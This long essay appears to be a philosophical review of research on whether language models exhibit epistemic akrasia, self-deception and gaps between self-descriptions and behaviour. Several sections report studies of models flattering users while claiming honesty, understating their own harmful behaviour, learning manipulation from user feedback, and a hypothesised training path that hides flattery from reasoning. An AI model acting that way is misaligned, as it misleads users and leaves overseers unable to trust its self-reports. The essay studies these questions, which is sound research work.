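In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers from the internal states of four small models. The probes worked best when they read those states at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct scored 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.74 when the model was instead asked whether its answer was true.

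Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose among them. Where the model showed no preference for the right answer, this sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. But a probe learns from examples labeled right or wrong, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. The probes also transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills.

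There is better evidence that models use their confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probability it gave to its first answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right.

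If Gemma starts with confidence *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, its confidence should become

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

This is below one half exactly when *p* is less than *a*, so an ideal reasoner should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer from it, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below a sharp threshold and usually kept its answer if its confidence was above it. But the thresholds were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 for advisers that were 50, 60 and 70 percent accurate. Gemma's confidence predicted which answers it kept, but it gave up many that it had good reason to keep, even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss.

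When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched after contrary advice only 39 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent when it could not. This difference disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. So a model may keep a conclusion partly because the conclusion is its own, which is not evidence that the reasoning was sound. An agent defending its earlier work can usually see that work, so this bias could affect the agent more than the sharp threshold does.

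A steering experiment provides causal evidence that a language model's confidence affects whether it answers a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. It declined to answer 66.5 percent of the time when they steered its internal states towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent of the time when they steered them towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in Gemma's confidence in the options explained about two-thirds of the effect. However, the experiment did not test whether Gemma would keep an answer that someone had challenged.

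Other results in the same paper make dissociation look less likely. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, including GPT-4o, a model's stated confidence helped predict when it would decline to answer, even after accounting for its answer probabilities. In Gemma, a probe on the internal state just before the answer partly predicted both measures of confidence. A model's stated confidence therefore seems to draw on some of the same information as its decisions.

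The probe on that internal state in Gemma also scored only 0.59 at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas Agolli's hypothetical signal would score 0.95 on the same scale. GPT-4o's answer probabilities came closer, at 0.90, but nobody had warned GPT-4o that its reasoning was defective. A signal that is generally reliable might be much less reliable after a credible warning.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a wider gap between what models say and what they decide. Their ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, gained a point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored nothing for declining. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if

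*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent confident. Yet the models almost never declined to answer, even on the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on that exam averaged 67 percent at the higher penalties. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

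These results may be compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose prompt told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. Confidence may affect which questions a model declines once it is inclined to decline some, while a larger penalty does not create that inclination. Wang and colleagues also concede that the models' internal probabilities might fit their decisions better than their stated confidence does.

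Even so, the results don't support a model overruling its self-assessment. Wang and colleagues found that all ten models would have scored better on the exam if they had applied the formula to their own stated confidence. Here the self-assessment was a better guide than the policy the models followed, so a veto based on it would have helped.

Agolli admits that no study shows the full pattern in a current system. The experiments test whether answers are correct, which does not establish whether the reasoning was sound, because flawed reasoning can produce a correct answer and misleading information can lead sound reasoning to a wrong one. Nor has anyone shown that a signal of whether the reasoning is sound guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning, while the model cannot use that signal to assess itself. He cites evidence that models can report little about their internal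 states, and proposes experiments to look for the full pattern.

### Why agreement is a poor target

If a veto can do harm, a developer might instead reward the agent whenever its conclusions and its self-assessment agree, and let training determine which of them changes. Agolli argues that the agent would earn this reward whether the change repaired its reasoning or damaged it. He describes an auditing agent that concludes that someone paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in this ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly judges the conclusion unjustified but keeps it. Its conflict looks the same as that of the agent that examined the software library, but the auditing agent should give up its conclusion, whereas the other agent needs a better-informed self-assessment.

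Agolli makes this precise with two groups of 1,000 warned cases. In each group, 100 conclusions are sound, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion, and the agent keeps 140. The groups differ only in how many of those 140 are sound. A developer could make the self-assessment agree with what the agent keeps by using either a veto or what Agolli calls an echo, a self-assessment that approves whatever the agent keeps.

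| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions among the 140 kept | 95 | 45 |
| Agent's score, before and after a veto | 50, then 0 | −50, then 0 |
| Correct self-assessments, before and after an echo | 900, then 950 | 900, then 850 |

The veto makes the agent's conclusions worse in group A and better in group B, while the echo does the reverse to its self-assessment. All four changes produce perfect agreement and would therefore earn the full reward. An echo also makes the self-assessment useless as a check, because it can no longer provide any information beyond the conclusion itself.

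Agolli notes that no study has trained a model specifically for this kind of agreement, but he cites evidence that both a model's answers and its assessments of them can become less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting found that when models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

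Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it has a reason to examine the conclusion but doesn't automatically have to withdraw it. Even if the self-assessment is right 920 times in 1,000 overall, a developer who wants it to force withdrawals needs evidence that this would help the agent tell sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

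Developers should also give the self-assessment the information it lacks, either the signal itself or a record of how often the agent was right to keep its conclusions. In the worked example, the self-assessment would then approve the 101 disputed conclusions, since more than half are sound. The akrasia would disappear, and the agent would lose none of its sound conclusions. The self-assessment would still need checks of its own, or it would just repeat the agent's conclusions. An objection too weak to overturn a belief might still be a good reason to postpone an irreversible action.

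Agolli therefore defends akrasia only as second best, for an agent whose self-assessment lacks information that the agent already uses. He also leaves open whether such an agent is fully rational. A philosopher who thinks warnings should change beliefs could accept every score in his example and still call the agent's state irrational, though useful to it.

### How far the argument applies to values

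The scores in Agolli's example depend on knowing which conclusions are sound. An investigator can inspect the reasoning about a piece of code, and could also inspect an assistant's reasons for thinking that a business will fail. If an experienced reviewer persuaded the assistant that its low scores were unjustified, the investigator could measure whether the assistant would still do well to rely on them.

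The claim that honesty matters more than pleasing people is harder to test in this way. The argument could apply to easily recognised defects in reasoning about values, such as ignoring a consideration the agent itself accepts. But two people can reason carefully from the same facts and still rank honesty differently. To score their conclusions, a researcher would first have to decide which ranking was right. If she used a panel's verdicts instead, she would be measuring agreement with the panel.

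The argument applies better to actions that people can judge by their results. Agolli cites Arpaly's defence of acting against one's best judgment as a precedent for his own view. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an assistant does well to refuse requests that a clever argument has persuaded it that it should grant. The researcher could collect many such arguments, establish independently which requests were dangerous and count how often the refusals were right. The assistant's resistance would be a useful ability if it refused the dangerous requests and helped with most of the harmless ones, but mere stubbornness if it refused them all. The researcher would need to weigh the two kinds of error differently, since one dangerous answer may do more harm than many needless refusals.

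Agolli's warning about agreement applies most directly to values. An assistant rewarded for carrying out its decisions could change the decisions instead. Similarly, one rewarded for making its words and actions match could keep flattering people and start saying that pleasing them comes first.

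## Self-deception: self-descriptions that flatter

Unlike an epistemically akratic agent, who admits that one of their beliefs is unjustified, a self-deceived person thinks the evidence is on her side. She believes something false because she would like it to be true. Philosophers disagree about how this happens, and their accounts imply very different conditions for a language model to count as self-deceived.

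### Three accounts of self-deception

In *Deception and Division* (1985), Davidson describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor isn't encouraging. Carlos has good reason to think he will fail again, but the thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes he will pass. On Davidson's account, Carlos does this intentionally, and his belief that he will fail persists because it motivates his belief that he will pass.

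Davidson thinks this requires a divided mind. Carlos's wish to avoid pain causes his belief that he will pass, but it gives him no reason to believe it. This kind of influence is ordinary between two people. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, your wish causes her desire to see the flower without giving her a reason for it. Davidson suggests that one part of a mind can influence another in much the same way.

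The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* sets out two paradoxes for any account that models self-deception on deceiving someone else. The static paradox concerns the resulting state of mind, in which the self-deceiver would have to believe something and its opposite at once. The dynamic paradox concerns the process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that being aware of an intention to deceive yourself would interfere with carrying it out. Davidson's division helps with the static paradox, because Carlos can hold two opposed beliefs if he never brings them together. It helps less with the dynamic one, because the part of Carlos that forms the plan has to carry it out without the rest of him noticing, which makes that part look like a second, cunning person.

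Alfred Mele drops both the contradictory beliefs and the intention to deceive. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), he argues that someone enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if

1. the belief is false,
2. a motive biases how she treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to,
3. this biased treatment causes the belief, and not through some freak chain of events, and
4. the evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

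Mele's example of self-deception is Don, who hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his article. He reads the referees' comments and decides that they misunderstood him, though a neutral reader would see that the criticisms are fair. Don doesn't set out to fool himself, and he can be self-deceived without ever believing that the article is bad.

Mele draws on psychological research in which the cost of an error affects how much evidence a person requires. To put numbers on the idea, let *C* be the cost to Don of thinking his article good when it is bad, and *D* the cost of thinking it bad when it is good. He does best to accept that it is good when his confidence exceeds

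*C* / (*C* + *D*)

On Mele's account, if wrongly rejecting a flattering conclusion would hurt someone four times as much as wrongly accepting it, he accepts it once it is 20 percent likely. He needn't calculate this or notice it happening. Critics object that Mele has described a biased believer who lacks the inner tension of real self-deception. A man who keeps cancelling a medical appointment, for example, seems to have some idea of what the doctor would tell him.

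The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argued in 2011 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and may hesitate or look nervous. Someone who believes her own story gives no such signs, and other people are less likely to punish her if it turns out to be false. Von Hippel and Trivers count biased searching, interpreting and remembering as self-deception, so their account is compatible with much of Mele's. It also avoids both paradoxes, since natural selection can favour a bias that nobody intended, in people who never knew the truth.

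### How favourable the self-descriptions are

Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models of the time gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires when a prompt contained enough questions to reveal that it was a personality test. They compared each model's answers only with its other answers. Showing that models describe themselves *too* favourably would also require a record of what they do.

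*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared the altruism that 24 models claimed with their choices. Converted to percentages, the claims averaged 77.5 and the behaviour 65.6. Eighteen models claimed at least five points more altruism than they showed, and only one claimed at least five points less. Grok-4-fast had the widest gap, scoring 89 for its claims and 56 for its behaviour. But the size of these gaps means little, because agreeing strongly with statements about helping others isn't a forecast of how often one will help. The ranking of models is more informative than the 11.9-point average difference.

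Blandfort and Pawar avoid this problem, because their models predicted the same rates that the researchers measured. The direct predictions understated harmful behaviour by 0.19 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.42 on the evaluation of misuse under pressure. A preference for low numbers doesn't fully explain this, because asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general also raised the predicted scores on a test of ability. It made no difference on a measure where neither a higher nor a lower score would reflect well on the model. The favourable shift on harmful behaviour shrank from 0.15 to 0.09 when the models could read the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs repeating.

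On the misuse evaluation, first-person questions produced constant denials whichever named model they were about. This makes the flattering tilt look less self-serving, because the models may have learned how an assistant answers "would you?" without learning to favor themselves in particular.

Some errors in models' self-descriptions are not flattering. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that all 25 models rejected a description of themselves as deferential, which is flattering if they do give way to users. It also compared nine models' self-ratings with human ratings, each relative to other models, and found the two unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity. Qwen 3.5 rated itself average for responsiveness, while people placed it among the most responsive. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as the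 least guarded of the nine, but people found it slightly more guarded than average. Models are often wrong about themselves, and their errors tend to flatter them mainly when a question is about something harmful or creditable.

### Where the motive would lie

A false and flattering self-description meets Mele's first condition, but his second requires the model to have a motive, a desire that makes the belief attractive. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* showed that stable stated preferences aren't enough to establish a motive.

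Training can bias an assistant's self-descriptions without any desire on the assistant's part. When a rater asks an assistant whether it flatters people, she usually has no record of how it has behaved. "I tell people what I really think" sounds better than "I overpraise about one plan in three", so she may reward it whether or not it is true. Training then makes that answer more likely. The belief appeals to the rater, and the parameters that produce it persist because they lead to reward, much as genes persist because they help their carriers reproduce. This fits Trivers's account far better than Mele's.

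A version of his point about nervous liars may also apply to AI models. Suppose a developer rewards a model for claiming to be honest and penalises it for admitting to flattery in its reasoning. A model that keeps track of its flattery may mention it there and lose reward, so training could favour a model that never registers the flattery and has nothing to mention.

This is a hypothesis about training, and the studies of self-reports don't test it. Favourable self-descriptions could also come from pretraining, since much of the text about AI assistants is promotional. Post-training also doesn't always favour boasting. In Sofroniew and colleagues' study, the post-trained model rejected a compliment that its base version had accepted, although raters may like modesty too.

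Being rewarded for false self-descriptions is not enough to make a model self-deceived. An advertising leaflet can contain false claims that benefit its owner, but nobody would call it self-deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers describe a creature that takes in information and processes it in a biased way. A model resembles that creature only if it has information that bears on the truth and tends to misuse it.

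Two studies have found something like the habit. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a model on ratings from simulated users in therapy-style conversations, where 10 percent of the users would reward harmful replies. The training changed both the model's replies and its reasoning, which came to include justifications for the behaviour that the ratings had encouraged. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) trained models towards some behaviour, then gave them written principles that opposed it. According to another model that judged their reasoning, the longer the models had been trained, the more they distorted the principles to fit what they had learned to do.

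Both papers call this motivated reasoning, but the second also reports that it arose regardless of the direction of training. People's motivated reasoning favours what they would like to be true, whereas these models' reasoning favoured whatever training had reinforced, as we would expect if the reward produced it without any desire. An older survey, *AI Deception* (2023), suggested that self-deception might already be emerging in models' reasoning, and cited an experiment by Turpin and colleagues. After a series of examples in which option (a) was always right, a model invented convoluted arguments for choosing (a) again, though it is hard to see why anyone would want that conclusion to be true.

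### Essays about Putin

People also adopt convenient beliefs that fit what they have already done. Someone who writes an essay against her own view tends to move towards the essay's position. Psychologists find that this shift is larger, or only happens, when she thinks she chose to write the essay. They usually explain it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's attitude. An assistant that has just praised a weak plan might similarly rate the plan more highly afterwards.

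In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for this pattern. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution in statistics. They told it that an unrelated task would follow, then asked it to rate Putin on four questions, using its broad knowledge and ignoring the essay. Its ratings shifted strongly towards the position it had argued.

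The second study, with 900 runs, added the illusion of choice. Half the prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. The other half said that it could choose freely, but that the researchers had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. Subtracting the ratings after the neutral essay gives these shifts, in standard deviations of the ratings:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | "Free" to choose |
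|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Choice increased the shift by about a third in both directions. The result hardly changed when Lehr and colleagues controlled for another model's ratings of the essays, which they did in case GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose. They conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a human sense of self.

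The table also shows how unlike people the model was. An order to write the essay produced about three-quarters of the shift that choice did, whereas people who write under orders typically shift little. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may be a plainer effect, in which praise in the context window makes further praise more likely. They also describe their effects as far larger than those in human experiments, but that comparison is unsafe. Their measure was

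*d* = difference between average ratings / spread of ratings within a group

The spread here comes from rerunning one model, whose answers naturally vary less than those of different people in a human experiment, and a small spread makes *d* large.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, and in some runs the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin still shifted in those runs. Dissonance can't explain a shift that follows someone else's essay, because the model hasn't acted against its attitude. Cummins and colleagues add that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's.

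That last claim is too general. Kumaran and colleagues' Gemma stuck to a visible answer much less when they attributed it to another model, so authorship can matter. Cummins and colleagues also didn't vary free choice, which is the manipulation the argument for selfhood depends on. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they have new data that invalidate the criticism, and point out that they had claimed only mimicry of human dissonance, not sentience. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) also mentions replications with essays on Xi Jinping and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison between choice and orders.

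A repeat would need to disguise the experiment, because offering a free choice with a nudge is a standard instruction in dissonance research, and the results are probably in a model's training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows that naming an experiment can greatly change a model's answers. In a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several scripted participants gave the same obviously wrong answer before the model replied. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but conformed 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, often stating the correct answer before giving the group's. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either prompt.

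Cummins and colleagues and Lehr and colleagues both found that favourable text in a conversation raises later ratings, whoever wrote it. This is the firmest result that applies to the flattering assistant. If the assistant praises the plan and later gives it a higher private score, that is only weak evidence that it has persuaded itself the plan is good. A researcher could test this by pasting in the same praise under another reviewer's name and checking whether the score rises as much.

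### Lying, ignorance and self-knowledge

A liar knows the truth and says something else, and an ignorant speaker lacks the information. A self-deceiver, on Mele's account, has evidence that points to the truth but mishandles it. An AI system's false self-description could be a case of lying, ignorance or self-deception, depending on what the system has access to.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without reference to intentions. A model's output is deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available in its training data or context, and if misleading a trusting reader helps the model follow its instructions. By this definition, the assistant's praise is deceptive if the developer has told it to keep users happy, since the score of 3 out of 10 is in its context. The assistant's claim to put honesty first is harder to classify,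 because the context may contain nothing about its conduct when it makes the claim, and no document in its training data recorded how often it would later flatter people.

Models sometimes seem able to report facts about themselves that nobody has told them. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. A model could predict its own answers better than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's answers. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on behaviour that the training examples never described. Models trained to choose risky gambles, for example, then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code said that their code was insecure, so a self-description can be both accurate and unflattering. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, added the internal pattern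 for a concept to a model's states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials.

These abilities are narrower than knowing how one usually behaves. Blandfort and Pawar used Binder and colleagues' approach to train four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had been trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The gains didn't carry over to other evaluations, and learning to predict single answers didn't make the models better at predicting overall rates.

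Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason. A model's answer to one prompt depends on internal states that exist while it processes that prompt, so training can teach it to report on them. Its rate of flattery across thousands of conversations exists only as a tendency built into its parameters, and no single run of the network represents it. If they are right, a model without such training isn't hiding the true answer when asked how often it flatters people, because it has no such answer to hide. Betley and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, since the preference for risk that their models reported is also a general tendency. But those models were trained strongly toward risk, and an ordinary assistant's habits are more mixed.

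Ignorance therefore remains the best explanation of most inaccurate self-reports, but it doesn't explain why the errors are so often favourable. A biased source of information could explain that without any self-deception. Someone who has learned about her family only from its Christmas letters will think too well of it, even if she has no wish to.

### What the assistant would have to know

The flattery example doesn't yet qualify as self-deception on Davidson's account or Mele's. Davidson's account requires the assistant to believe that it puts pleasing people first and, because of that belief, to bring itself to believe the opposite. Nothing suggests that this happens. Mele's account fits in part, since the avowal may be false and a conversation containing both the low score and the praise supplies evidence against it. But the assistant made the avowal before that evidence existed, and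 nobody has identified a desire that biases how it treats the evidence. The functional account fits better if training rewarded the avowal for sounding good and the assistant has some access to the unwelcome truth.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) comes closest to testing for such access. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as motivated. They trained probes on the models' internal states, using only cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Before a model wrote anything, a probe could predict a switch about as well as GPT-5-nano could after reading the full reasoning. A probe on the states at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

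So the internal states carry information about what influenced the answer, even when the written reasoning leaves it out. In two of the models, a probe could also identify the option the hint favoured with more than 86 percent accuracy, and its accuracy was high even when the model hadn't followed the hint. But a probe that detects when a hint changed the model's answer may not be detecting the answer the model would otherwise have given. It might detect only that the question is hard and the hint persuasive. The hints also concerned exam questions, whereas the unwelcome truth in a case of self-deception is about the assistant itself.

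A closer test would show the assistant its own praise and ask whether it was candid. If the assistant answered "yes, entirely" while a probe trained on other systems' reviews classified its internal states as "overpraised", the assistant would at least represent the truth internally. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant also used that information in other decisions. Suppose it can either review a plan itself or hand it to a blunter system, and it is rewarded more for an accurate verdict. If it regularly hands over plans by hopeful authors while still claiming that it never flatters anyone, it has access to the fact it denies.

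That would leave open whether it was lying. A self-deceiver should misjudge evidence only when it is about itself, and should do so even when it has nothing to lose by being honest. A researcher could show the assistant a log of 100 reviews, 40 of which overpraised the plan, and ask how honest the reviewer is. In half the trials the researcher would say that the log is the assistant's own, and in the rest that it belongs to another system. Blandfort and Pawar found that models were no more accurate with their own records than with another model's, but they did not compare leniency. If the assistant excused the 40 reviews only when it believed they were its own, it would be treating evidence much as Don treats his referees' comments.

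## What each concept requires of a mind, and what neural networks have

The test with the log of 100 reviews assumes that an assistant could have a motive for excusing its own work. All five accounts make similar assumptions because philosophers developed the accounts for people, who plainly have feelings, memories and motives.

| Account | What it presupposes | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
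|---|---|---|
| Alief | Automatic and deliberate processes, and feeling | Single runs of the network, written reasoning, and internal representations of emotion |
| In-between belief | Dispositions to act and think, perhaps also to have experiences | Tendencies to produce certain text or actions |
| Fragmented belief | Stored information that is available only in some situations | Facts stored in the parameters, and text in the context window |
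| Akrasia | A judgment that normally governs action | A conclusion, written or internal, that influences the reply |
| Self-deception | A motive that makes a belief welcome | Stable preferences, or a bias left by training |

Fragmented belief is the easiest to apply to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's state at the last token. Information from earlier tokens reaches that state through a component called attention, so a score of 3 out of 10 earlier in the conversation affects the next word of a reply only if attention carries it there. A model can therefore fail to use information it has, even without a special mechanism for keeping beliefs apart.

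Models also have dispositions, so in-between belief applies to them too, unless the dispositions must include experiences such as surprise or unease.

Akrasia and self-deception require more. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats beliefs as a system's picture of how the world is, and desires as its picture of a goal or its ranking of possible outcomes. On these definitions, many AI systems have both. But a ranking isn't by itself a motive for believing something. A chess program ranks positions, but that ranking wouldn't lead it to misread evidence about its own play.

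Akrasia requires judgments that normally guide action. Schmied and colleagues' model usually ignored its own correct calculation of which button to press, so any single instance is hardly a lapse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three older open models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it, so a network can make a judgment without taking the matching action.

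### Automatic and deliberate processing

Alief presupposes two kinds of process, as do the dual-process theories of psychology. In the version Daniel Kahneman popularized, System 1 is fast and automatic, while System 2 is slow and takes effort. In a language model, the obvious counterpart of System 1 is a forward pass, a single run of the network that produces one token, and the obvious counterpart of System 2 is a chain of thought.

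The design of a transformer gives this comparison some support. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can't return to an early layer until the program writes a token and runs the network again. If a network has *L* layers and writes *k* tokens of reasoning before it begins its answer, the number of successive steps available is at most

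(*k* + 1) × *L*

A model with 60 layers can take 60 steps to produce an immediate answer, and 12,060 if it first writes 200 tokens of reasoning. Written reasoning lets a model do longer calculations, much as pencil and paper do for a person.

But a forward pass isn't purely automatic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces a technique called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an internal state generally disposes a model to say, now or later. For a state *h* at layer *l*, the researchers measured how a small change in *h* alters the network's final states, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand prompts:

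*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*l*)

Multiplying a state by *J*ₗ and converting the result into token scores gives a short list of words. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

States that the model could readily put into words also had other uses. When "France" is active among them, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these states, Claude still interacted normally, spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities.

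A single forward pass therefore contains both routine processing and something like silent reasoning. This helps the case for alief in models, because that case no longer depends on treating the chain of thought as System 2. A model's habit of opening with praise might bypass the states that support silent reasoning, while its verdict on the plan relies on them.

Feeling complicates this picture because in an alief it belongs to the automatic response, while in these models at least some of what resembles feeling is in processing that they can report and reason with. After post-training, reactions such as empathy appear among the reportable states while the model is still reading the user's message, and panic can appear there without showing in the output. The technique used to find these states is approximate, since it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

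A chain of thought is not always deliberation. A model produces it through the same forward passes as its other text, and can acquire a way of reasoning as a habit. When the answer does not follow the reasoning, as in the button game, the text may only look like deliberation.

The same research gives some support to applying akrasia to models. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, although the training had not directly taught that behaviour. Removing the states the training had implanted largely reversed the improvement. So what a model is disposed to say on reflection can influence what it does, and akrasia presupposes roughly this kind of connection.

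### Whether architecture matters

These comparisons matter less if attitudes don't depend on a system's inner workings. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that belief depends only on behaviour, conscious experience and the cognitive dispositions that connect them. On this view, an alien that acted, felt and reasoned about plaid dungarees just like someone who finds them hideous would also believe they are hideous, however different its insides were.

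Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want a scientific theory of belief to describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that this would be a science of humans, or of mammals, and that denying that AI systems have beliefs just because they are built differently would cut inquiry short. He compares belief to extraversion. Psychologists might discover how the brain produces extraversion, but being an extravert consists in acting and reacting like one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly concludes that many theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires, though it notes that psychofunctionalists, who tie mental states more closely to how human minds work, may disagree.

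Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. If he is right and language models have no experience, the label "in-between" applies at best to everything they seem to believe, including that Paris is the capital of France. The label then can't be used to distinguish an assistant that flatters people from one that is consistently honest.

Schwitzgebel therefore proposes the term "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", for a state that requires only behavioural dispositions and the cognitive dispositions that can be defined in terms of them. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it says so when asked, relies on the fact when it is relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions and doesn't waver without new evidence. An in-between case of belief* would then be a mixed pattern of behaviour, so the concept could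 describe the flattery example.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models generally fell short of belief*, except on widely shared common knowledge. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. Newer models are probably more consistent, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggest. But a model's avowal of honesty must also affect its behaviour when honesty is relevant and nobody has asked about it.

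Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look inside the model. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering her bets, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every internal state of a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree:

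- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** it affects what the model writes, as a belief should.

An earlier experiment shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had some training on other negations. The probes had apparently found something that usually accompanied truth in the original sentences.

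The standards are harder to apply to values. Researchers can check a probe against facts such as the location of Paris, but there is no settled answer to whether honesty matters more than pleasing people. They would have to develop the probe on settled facts and rely on uniformity to extend it to values. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction representing truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

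Divided minds also score badly by design. A model with Lewis's two maps of Princeton would fail the test of coherence, even though each map might reliably guide its actions. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a system could track the truth piecemeal, and in some sense have beliefs, without a single belief-like representation. A low score might therefore mean that a model's beliefs are divided or that it has none, and researchers would need other evidence to tell which.

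### Whether the words express anything

A more radical objection is that the assistant's statement about honesty has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, begin with cases in which a speaker's intention determines what she has said. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that intentions settle which meaning a word has, and extend the argument to language in general.

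Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that language models can't have the necessary intentions, partly because of how they process information and partly because training on text alone gives them no information about the things that words refer to. If so, a model that outputs "honesty matters more to me than pleasing people" isn't avowing anything, and there is strictly no say-do gap. But users could still trust the sentence and act on the model's false praise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs. Developers would therefore face the same practical problem, even if "say-do gap" is the wrong term for it.

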